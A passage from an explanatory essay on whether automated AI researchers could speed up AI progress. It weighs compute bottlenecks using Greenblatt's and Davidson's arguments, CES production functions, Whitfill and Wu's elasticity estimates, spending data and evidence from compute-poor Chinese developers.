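| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
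| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | nobody above today's median | today's mix | everyone close to today's best |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp matters about as much, AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would do little better has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at about the level companies have today.

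Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, give a shorter version of the argument. They write that AI progress "would likely slow dramatically" if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and offer this as a reason to think that more or faster researchers could speed it up substantially.

That conclusion needs a further assumption. Take the earlier example in which half of a job cannot go any faster, and suppose that half is experiments. If researchers become ten times slower, the job takes 5.5 times as long, but if they become ten times faster, it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Under the square-root rule from the discussion of bottlenecks, a tenfold change in labour makes progress about three times slower or three times faster. The slowdown is large in both cases, so the thought experiment shows that labour matters now, which Besiroglu and Erdil don't deny, but it doesn't show how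 much faster progress would be with more labour.

Greenblatt illustrates this objection with wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. He is sceptical that AI research works this way, because its compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and the field kept advancing with very different mixes of people and chips. He also notes that companies cannot buy much faster researchers at any price, so nothing has pushed them towards an ideal balance. But the growth in compute doesn't settle the matter, because the largest training runs grew too, and the number of tests companies could run close to that size did not grow as much.

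In his other reply, Greenblatt imagines aliens who have as much compute as humans but think 50 times more slowly, with no researcher better than our median. They could make the same argument about wheat and conclude that faster researchers would hardly help them, but we can see that they would clearly be wrong. Compared with automated researchers, we might be like those aliens. Greenblatt concludes that without specific evidence about where the gains run out, we should expect similar effects in both directions.

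In the half-and-half example, the slow aliens would spend about 98% of each project thinking and coding, and would notice that their chips were mostly idle. Human researchers instead report a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, which is some evidence that compute already limits them. Greenblatt accepts that SlowCorp's staff would see something different, but doubts that anyone can know how close today's companies are to the limit without experiments that vary the amount of labour. A backlog also doesn't show that the queued experiments are well chosen, free of bugs or as small as they could be.

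Greenblatt admits several other differences between the two steps and tries to correct for some of them. Because large teams are harder to coordinate, he has SlowCorp lose only four fifths of its staff while AutomatedCorp's grows fiftyfold. Losing the few best researchers may hurt more than having many of them helps. A week is also too short for people to easily start and finish anything, and SlowCorp would be using research methods designed for a company with much more labour. If it had always been slow, it would probably have developed more suitable methods and lost less.

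### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel became much more confident during 2026 that AI research will accelerate. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

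Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

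The philosopher Toby Ord points out that these systems are much better at proving things than at asking deep questions or finding new fields of study. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs such abilities even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can matter more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know which recipe trains a better model. Systems that persistently work through thousands of narrow questions, using knowledge from many neighbouring fields, could therefore be more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians.

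Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could carry information across long texts and let chips work in parallel. Sholto Douglas believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field was short of people who could combine existing ideas, at least in this case. But the right combination is easier to pick out in hindsight, and researchers in 2015 would have had to test it against many others that looked equally promising.

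An obvious objection is that mathematicians don't need training runs. A proof-checking program can confirm a formal proof on an ordinary computer, but an AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. This difference also affects how the AI learns. Chan and colleagues describe how models improved at mathematics by making their own attempts and learning from whether they succeeded. A company can generate far more attempts when checking each one takes little compute than when it takes a thousand chips overnight.

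In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a related objection from Cindy Wu, who argued on X that most of the work is in choosing a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel says AI research has good measures, such as the loss, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These measures may make results easy to verify, but producing the results can still take a lot of compute, since the last measure requires a company to train a whole model before testing it.

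The analogy is closest for small tests. Anyone with eight suitable chips can check a proposed improvement to the GPT-2 project in a few minutes, and an AI can work through ideas there almost as it works through conjectures. In a larger study, using up to about $100,000 of computing, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in other subjects. Automated researchers could write a thousand new filters in a day, but they would still have to train models on the filtered text to find out which worked best.

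## How faster researchers convert into faster progress

An AI that writes data filters a thousand times as fast as a person can save a company only the time it spent writing filters. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers in 1967. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a blog post about programming with AI, gives the example of a cook who spends 15 minutes chopping vegetables and 45 minutes roasting them. Buying pre-cut vegetables shortens the preparation to one minute, which is 15 times as fast, but the whole job only drops from 60 minutes to 46, which is 1.3 times as fast.

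The same rule applies to the earlier example, in which coding is half of the work and infinitely fast coding at most doubles the output. But researchers can change what they do when part of their work gets faster.

### From faster coding to faster researchers

Amdahl's law compares how long the same list of tasks takes before and after some of them get faster. METR (2026) uses an imaginary software engineer to show what happens when the list changes. The engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI then halves the time each piece of code takes. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the engineer may keep spending four hours on each activity and write eight pieces of code. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a speedup of 50%.

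The gain in value usually lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new ones, because the extra code is useful but worth less than the first four pieces. If value is the square root of documents times pieces of code, as METR assumes for illustration, value rises by 41%. When AI makes coding five times as fast, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. So people who correctly report that their current work would take three times as long without AI may be producing only 2.2 times as much value as they would without it.

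Kwa (2026) gives a general formula for a researcher who divides time between coding and everything else, and always does so in the most productive way. If coding took a share β of the time before AI and becomes g times as fast, then

researcher speed-up = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. At σ = 0, the researcher needs both in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If β is one half, making coding ten times as fast makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^β, and the same improvement in coding makes the researcher 3.2 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would make the researcher at most four times as fast.

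### Adding compute

Faster researchers still need chips. To work out how much faster AI software would improve, both sides use a formula that economists developed for factories and whole economies, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are scaled to equal 1 today, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour and Y = 3 means three times today's pace. At today's mix of inputs, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − α)%. In his Forethought article, Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, to 0.5, so both inputs matter equally at the start.

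The remaining number, ρ, describes how well one input replaces the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses in place of ρ in the same function. If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), the inputs are substitutes and research can continue without experiments. At ρ = 0.5, for example, a company with no experiment compute would still progress at a quarter of today's pace, which is hard to believe as a literal description of machine learning.

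The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 (σ = 1), but as ρ gets closer to 0 it approaches a simpler one called Cobb-Douglas, Y = K^α × L^(1−α). With α at 0.5 and compute fixed, this is the square-root rule from the earlier discussion of bottlenecks. If ρ is negative (σ below 1), the inputs are complements and a shortage of either holds back progress. In the extreme case, σ = 0, research needs the inputs in fixed proportions and Y equals the smaller of K and L.

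Suppose a company gets ten times the research labour with the same compute, and ρ is −0.2. L^ρ is then 10^−0.2, or 0.63, while the compute term stays at 1. With α = 0.5, the average of the two is 0.815. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2.8, so the company's software improves 2.8 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of labour and values of ρ, with the same compute and α.

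| Research labour | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.41× | 1.40× | 1.38× | 1.33× | 1× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 3.9× | 2.0× | 1× |
| 900× | 30× | 10× | 4.8× | 2.0× | 1× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 5.6× | 2.0× | 1× |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32× | 5.7× | 2× | 1× |

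If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, extra labour alone doesn't increase output, because a company can't turn its researchers' spare time into chips. Infinitely fast coding, by contrast, doubled a researcher's output because the researcher could spend the saved time on the other half of the job.

The row for 900 times the labour matches the scenario that Forethought put to five AI researchers. Their direct estimates averaged about 5, close to the result for ρ = −0.4, although the scenario let compute keep growing.

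Doubling labour gives almost the same result for every ρ between −1 and 0, so a company that doubled its staff could hardly tell which value was right. Davidson notes that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Millions of automated researchers would change the ratio by several factors of ten, and Davidson calls extrapolating that far "truly heroic". He adds that economists use this formula because it is mathematically convenient, and that as far as he knows they have little evidence for its exact shape.

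The table also leaves out the chips needed to run the extra researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that AutomatedCorp, their fully automated company, uses a fifth of its compute to run its AI researchers. If that fifth came out of experiments, K would fall to 0.8. With 900 times the labour, progress would then be about 11% slower than in the table at ρ = 0 and 19% slower at ρ = −0.4. The loss is larger when the inputs are stronger complements because experiments are then scarcer relative to labour.

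### How fast progress could ever get

The bottom row of the table follows from a short derivation. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2 it falls from 1 to 0.63 with ten times the labour and to 0.06 with a million times. In the limit, the labour term disappears. With K still at 1, what remains is

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5, this ceiling is 2⁵ = 32 at ρ = −0.2, about 6 at −0.4 and 2 at −1. At −0.1 it is 1,024, so small changes in ρ near zero greatly change the ceiling. Close to the ceiling, doubling the chips would almost double progress, while doubling the labour would add almost nothing.

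The ceiling limits how fast software improves, not how far it can improve. Davidson wasn't sure why Epoch AI expected that, at a σ of 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4), an explosion would end before a tenfold gain in efficiency. He reconstructed the argument from the ceiling, which is about six times today's pace. But software improving at that pace would eventually pass a tenfold gain, so the argument works only if new ideas also get harder to find as software improves.

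Davidson uses the ceiling to argue against strong complementarity. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling somewhere between about 2 and 100. He imagines giving an AI company trillions of researchers today, all as intelligent as any AI could be, but no new chips. He finds it implausible that the company's software would improve less than 10 times as fast as it does now, so he rejects values of ρ below about −0.3. He also somewhat doubts that the ceiling is below 30, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

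This argument is strongest against the lowest ceilings. Even half of the fourfold gain that perfect code might bring would reach the ceiling at ρ = −1, leaving no room for gains from better ideas or smaller tests. A ceiling of 6 is easier to defend, because real code would fall well short of perfect and removing bugs brings only a one-time gain.

Davidson accepts that a sceptic could argue that the maximum speed really is low, because each new result still takes a training run even when a company runs its experiments as efficiently as possible. The sceptic might add that nobody has reliable intuitions about trillions of superintelligent researchers. Several of the researchers interviewed expected less than a fivefold speed-up from 900 times the labour, which gives this position some support.

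A low ρ could still be right for the moderate increases in labour that companies will see first, even if the low ceiling it implies is wrong. The formula assumes that ρ stays the same however much labour a company adds, but researchers with abundant labour might invent methods that need fewer experiments. An implausible ceiling could therefore mean that the formula fails for extreme amounts of labour, rather than that ρ is close to zero today. The first tenfold increase in labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 2.4 times as fast if it is −0.4, so the choice between these values hardly matters at that scale.

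Davidson thinks the difference between 0 and −0.2 is also small until labour has grown more than 1,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, because with 900 times the labour, the speed-up is already 30-fold at 0 but 10-fold at −0.2.

The ceiling on speed depends heavily on α as well as on ρ, which measures how well labour replaces compute, though Davidson treats α as less important. At ρ = −0.2, changing α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6, and changing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 410. Sholto Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make DeepMind's Gemini programme five times as fast, which corresponds to an α of about 0.7 at ρ = 0.

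### Is either input already the scarce one?

Setting α to 0.5 assumes that labour and compute matter about equally today. In a discussion of Davidson's article, Greenblatt objected that this balance would be an astonishing coincidence. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could set his own labour and compute to 1, assume the same α and ρ = −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress at most about six times as fast as he does. But today's AI companies, staffed by ordinary humans, already make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would.

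Davidson replied that Bob would have no use for more compute, because he couldn't even use the chips he had. Bob's mistake would then be his α. If Bob supplies, say, a thousandth of today's research labour, the formula calibrated to our world with ρ = −0.4 puts his progress at about 1/200 of ours, and 1% more compute would speed him up by only 0.06%. His α should therefore be 0.06, not 0.5. That puts his ceiling at more than 1,100 times his own pace, which is the same speed as six times ours.

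The formula holds despite the objection, but only if α is near 0.5 today. As evidence that it is, Davidson notes that AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries while researchers keep wanting more compute, which suggests that researchers and compute are both valuable. Another participant replied that the salaries weren't that high, and that companies might hire famous researchers partly to impress investors. Meta's pay offers later rose to within about a factor of ten of its spending on compute. This evidence makes it unlikely that either input is worthless, but it is consistent with an α of either 0.5 or 0.7.

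The simple formula is harder to reconcile with history. Greenblatt estimates that over about 13 years, compute for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while research labour grew 1,000- or perhaps 10,000-fold. If ρ is −0.4, labour grew 10,000-fold and the inputs are in balance now, then 1% more labour at the start of that period would have sped up progress by only about 0.025%. Hiring researchers would have been nearly pointless, which Greenblatt doubts. At ρ = −0.2 the figure is about 0.14%, which is easier to believe. He adds that if the inputs were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, but they seem to have spent a growing share.

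Davidson found this compelling and agreed that anyone using the simple formula should take ρ to be above −0.2. But he offered sceptics a better version, in which K counts near-frontier experiments, meaning tests that use a sizeable fraction of the compute in the largest current training run. If a company's compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these tests than before, so companies have to keep buying chips just to keep K constant. Davidson guesses that the number of these tests has fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour, adjusted for duplicated work and less able recruits, has grown perhaps tenfold. On those figures, a ρ of −0.4 fits the history reasonably well. This version depends on whether researchers need tests that large.

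Greenblatt also suggested how a low ceiling could exist without the CES formula. More compute might always help, while more labour could multiply progress only up to a fixed limit, because eventually nobody could design the experiments any better. He finds this somewhat plausible, but it oddly implies that if a company kept expanding its staff and chips together, adding staff would eventually stop helping. Davidson didn't find that so strange, since some experiments may be too small to teach researchers anything about the largest models.

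### Greenblatt's version

For moderate changes, Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to strong complementarity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains his estimate:

pace of software progress = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff worked X times as fast, with X times the experiment compute, should progress about X times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. He is also unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible.

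If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up in this calculation. Overall progress therefore becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

To double the overall pace, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. If the exponent on labour were 0.7, they would need to work only 3.7 times as fast, and if it were 0.3, 21 times as fast. Kwa uses the same exponents but finds that a doubling requires researchers to work only 3.5 times as fast, because his calculation leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger runs. Forecasts can therefore seem to contradict each other when they differ only in which measure of progress they double.

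A large speedup in coding produces a much smaller speedup in overall AI progress. Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast, and coding was half of a researcher's job. By Kwa's formula with σ = 1, researchers become √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. Software progress then becomes about 1.8 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, and overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic expects an even larger loss. In its system card, or technical report, for Mythos Preview, the company reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. If "productivity" means how fast people work, staff would have to work about 40 times as fast. With Greenblatt's other assumptions, that implies an exponent on labour of only about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical that the effect is so weak, and says the survey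 answers may reflect a general impression rather than working speed.

These calculations hold compute fixed, but in practice companies keep adding more. Kwa considers a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as fast. The extra compute contributes a factor of 8^0.45, or about 2.5, and the faster researchers contribute a factor of about 2, so research progresses about 5.1 times as fast. AI's contribution is the smaller of the two, and with fixed compute research would progress only about twice as fast.

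### More, faster and smarter researchers

The production function uses a single number for research labour, but hiring more researchers, making them faster and making them smarter have different effects. Greenblatt distinguishes between serial acceleration, where everyone works X times as fast, and parallel acceleration, where the company has X times as many people with similar skills. He considers parallel acceleration much less useful. People in a larger company duplicate one another's work, spend more time coordinating and still have to wait for earlier results before starting steps that depend on them.

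Greenblatt and Lifland put rough numbers on this by comparing imaginary companies. They assume that growing from 800 to 4,000 employees multiplies effective labour by 5^0.7, or about 3.1. For growth from 4,000 to 200,000 they use an exponent of 0.3, so 50 times as many people count as only about 3.2 times the labour. They chose these exponents to make the thought experiment cautious and didn't measure them.

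With the exponent of 0.3, 900 times the labour has very different effects depending on how the company gets it.

| Form of the extra labour | Effective labour | Progress at ρ = 0 | Progress at ρ = −0.2 | Progress at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, 900 times as fast | 900× | 30× | 10× | 4.8× |
| 30 times as many, 30 times as fast | 83× | 9.1× | 5.7× | 3.8× |
| 900 times as many, same speed | 7.7× | 2.8× | 2.5× | 2.3× |

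Counting copies therefore exaggerates what an automated workforce could do. A million AI researchers who worked at human speed and mostly repeated one another's ideas might speed up progress less than a few thousand very fast ones. But an AI company, unlike an employer of humans, can choose to some extent between many slower copies and fewer faster ones.

Differences in researchers' ability fit the formula worst. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a staff all as good as the median employee with a staff all as good as the top employee. Their median guess was that the better staff would make AI progress six times as fast. Under the formula, a company that added only labour would need 36 times as much to get the same effect at ρ = 0, and about 100 times as much at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4 no amount would be enough, because adding labour alone can make progress at most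 5.7 times as fast.

Eight guesses are weak evidence, but there is a reason the same ceiling might not apply to ability. Extra staff can prepare more experiments, while a better researcher may also learn more from each one. Learning twice as much from every experiment would be like doubling K, which, without new chips, would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 11.3 times today's pace.

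## What has been measured about replacing compute with research labour

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to use AI companies to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and research labour. One estimate was far above 1, which would make the inputs substitutes, and the other was near 0, which would make them almost perfect complements.

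### Reading σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu could not watch a company swap researchers for chips, so they looked at how the mix of the two changed as prices changed. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher. In the production function from the previous section, σ determines how much more:

compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

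Suppose a researcher's salary can now buy ten times as much compute as before. If σ is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per researcher and splits its budget between the two in the same proportions. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget shrinks. If σ is 2, it uses 100 times as much, and compute's share grows.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this relationship to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's accounts from its early years, and filled the gaps from job adverts and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

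They had almost no data on research compute, so they estimated it by dividing Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three for every year. The ratio came from a press report that put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training.

With compute measured this way, the estimated σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need near-frontier experiments, so they divided research compute by training compute. This gives an estimated σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions.

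After allowing for errors in the data, the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and anything up to about 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. Neither range is very reliable, because the data cover only four companies.

### Why the two estimates are opposite

Both estimates reflect the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of a unit of compute fell and companies bought much more, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as those got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

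Suppose that over some years a company's wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, its staff grows tenfold, and both its research compute and its largest training run grow 1,000-fold. Compute per researcher rises 100-fold while the price of compute relative to wages falls to a tenth, so σ between researchers and compute is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher, so σ between researchers and near-frontier experiments is 0.5. The table shows what happens if research compute grows more slowly than the largest run.

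| Growth of research compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× (as fast as the largest run) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 300× | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100× | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two methods disagree less when research compute grows more slowly than training compute, but Whitfill and Wu's data don't allow for this because research compute is always a third of training compute there. The number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, is therefore constant by construction. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

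The problem is more serious than the footnote suggests. This version holds the number of experiments fixed, so only headcount can vary. It also controls for training compute, so its σ depends on whether companies employed fewer people for training runs of a given size when people were more expensive relative to chips. Headcount was about 0.1% higher for every 1% rise in relative wages, which gives the σ of −0.10. A company hiring as fast as it could, regardless of wages, would produce much the same estimate.

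The raw-compute estimate has a related weakness. It treats research compute as a third of training compute, so 2.58 reflects how fast training runs grew. Companies trained larger models mainly because larger models were better, and that growth is weak evidence about whether compute can replace researchers.

The ratio of one third also looks much too low. Denain and Wu's figures imply that R&D compute outside final training runs was between about three and nine times the compute in those runs. Because the method uses only proportional changes, this error affects the estimates only if the true ratio has changed over time. If research compute has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs, as Davidson argues in his Forethought article, both estimates should move towards 1, as the table shows.

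Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate of σ to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. If the two have equal weight today, a σ of 0.89 would let software progress become at most about 325 times as fast on fixed compute. That ceiling is very high, and close to what Davidson expects. The estimates for near-frontier experiments hardly change in most versions, but this is weaker evidence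 of robustness than it seems, because every version that keeps the fixed ratio also keeps the number of experiments constant.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't change the result, but the result changes completely. The test is weak with these data because training compute is already used as a proxy for research compute, so it was bound to absorb most of the variation.

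Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Economists still have no better evidence to cite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, cites the 2025 study for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements research labour, and leaves the question to future research.

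### Evidence borrowed from factories

The σ of 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed from US manufacturing comes from a working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014). The version published in *Econometrica* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

Oberfield and Raval's method is much stronger than anything yet possible for AI. They used census data on individual plants to see how much more capital plants use where labour is expensive. Wages differ across the United States partly for reasons unrelated to factory technology, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers.

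They did this because σ can't be estimated from trends over time alone. If factories use more machines per worker after wages rise, they may be responding to the wages, or new technology may have made machines more useful. Economists proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their marginal products over time cannot separate the two explanations. AI research has the same problem, because between 2014 and 2024 chips became cheaper while the transformer and scaling laws made large amounts of compute far more useful. Whitfill and Wu tried to deal with this by using local wages, as Oberfield and Raval did, but they had data on four companies instead of thousands of plants.

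Most of the flexibility that Oberfield and Raval found is within plants, where σ is only 0.3 to 0.5. The rest arises because, when wages rise, customers buy more from plants that use little labour. It isn't obvious whether an AI company is more like a single plant or a whole sector. If it is like a single plant, σ would be lower than the one Epoch AI used, and with equal weights on compute and labour, progress could never become more than twice as fast on fixed compute. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected more than that. If the company can move effort from projects that need many chips to projects that need few, it is more like a whole sector, where σ is higher.

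Oberfield and Raval find that if firms can develop new technology in response to prices, σ lies between their main estimate and 1. This gives some support to Davidson's argument that research methods would adapt to abundant labour, although it doesn't suggest that σ would rise above 1. The estimates that Oberfield and Raval review for ordinary capital and labour range from 0.5 to 1.6. The manufacturing evidence is a reason to take complementarity seriously, but its estimates of σ are too imprecise to forecast from.

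### How the two inputs have grown

Greenblatt's rough estimates of how compute and research labour have grown imply that compute per researcher has risen between 10,000- and 100,000-fold since 2012. Such a large change should help in estimating σ, but the dispute is about the opposite change, in which automation greatly increases the number of researchers per chip.

If the growth was steady, a thousandfold increase in research labour on today's chips would return the ratio of compute to labour to about where it was between 2015 and 2017. AI research was still advancing then, but the largest models were much smaller, so researchers could test an idea near full scale with far less compute than they would need today.

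Compute and staff have grown at more similar rates in recent years. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled or tripled each year, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year. On these estimates, compute per employee has at most doubled each year, which is too little to distinguish one value of σ from another.

Spending is more informative about α, the weight on compute. If a company divides its research budget as well as it can, an extra 1% of compute should raise research output in proportion to compute's share of that budget. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of three companies.

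| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | up to $2.9 billion | at least 59% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

The figure for Anthropic's staff costs includes other expenses that Epoch AI couldn't separate. The shares are also rough because staff costs cover people outside research, which overstates labour's share, and R&D compute includes final training runs, which understates it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate with a similar split, in which researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

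An α of 0.6 to 0.75 is higher than Davidson's 0.5 or Greenblatt's 0.45, which favours the sceptics. Even with σ at 1, ten times the labour would make progress about twice as fast if α is 0.7, compared with 3.2 times if α is 0.5. But inferring α from spending shares fails if companies can't hire as many good researchers as they want at the going salary. Another excellent researcher could then be worth much more than their pay, and the shares would understate the value of labour.

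To estimate σ from spending, economists would need to know how compute's share of the research budget changed as chips became cheaper. Greenblatt thinks the share rose, and Whitfill and Wu's reconstruction also shows a rise, but companies haven't published the data over time that would confirm this.

### Developers short of chips

Some companies have had to work with far fewer chips than their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and a speculative estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1 is ten times that.

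Epoch AI finds that the gap in ability between leading American and Chinese models hasn't changed much, even though Chinese companies have fewer chips. If chips determined the pace of progress, the gap should be widening. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with equally productive staff and a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its software only about 35% as fast as the leader. One explanation is that clever researchers can make up for having fewer chips. DeepSeek's staff did invent methods that save a great deal of compute, including a more efficient form of attention.

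The other explanation is that followers learn from experiments that the leaders paid for. Sometimes they only need to know that something can be done. After DeepMind announced its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from little more than an outline of the design. The rival scored 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used about half the training compute. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of o1.

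Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with its Claude models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's figure of over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax alone. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it.

A company that cheaply matches an existing result therefore hasn't shown that it could have discovered that result as cheaply. An automated research programme at the frontier would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

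Copying doesn't explain everything, because MiniMax and Z.ai still seem to need many experiments of their own. Companies with plenty of compute also produced the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, but they can pay researchers more. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

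American export controls come closer to a natural experiment, because they restrict Chinese companies' access to chips for political reasons. Economists could compare how those companies changed their mix of staff and compute with how companies elsewhere changed theirs. They would need several years of data on each company's research staff and experiment compute. They would also have to allow for copying, which reduces the number of experiments a company needs whatever the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu had DeepSeek data for only 2023 and 2024, and no direct measure of its experiment compute.

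### Experiments on research itself

One experiment that Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 is to give researchers random compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from that of ability, since the best-funded researchers are often also the most able.

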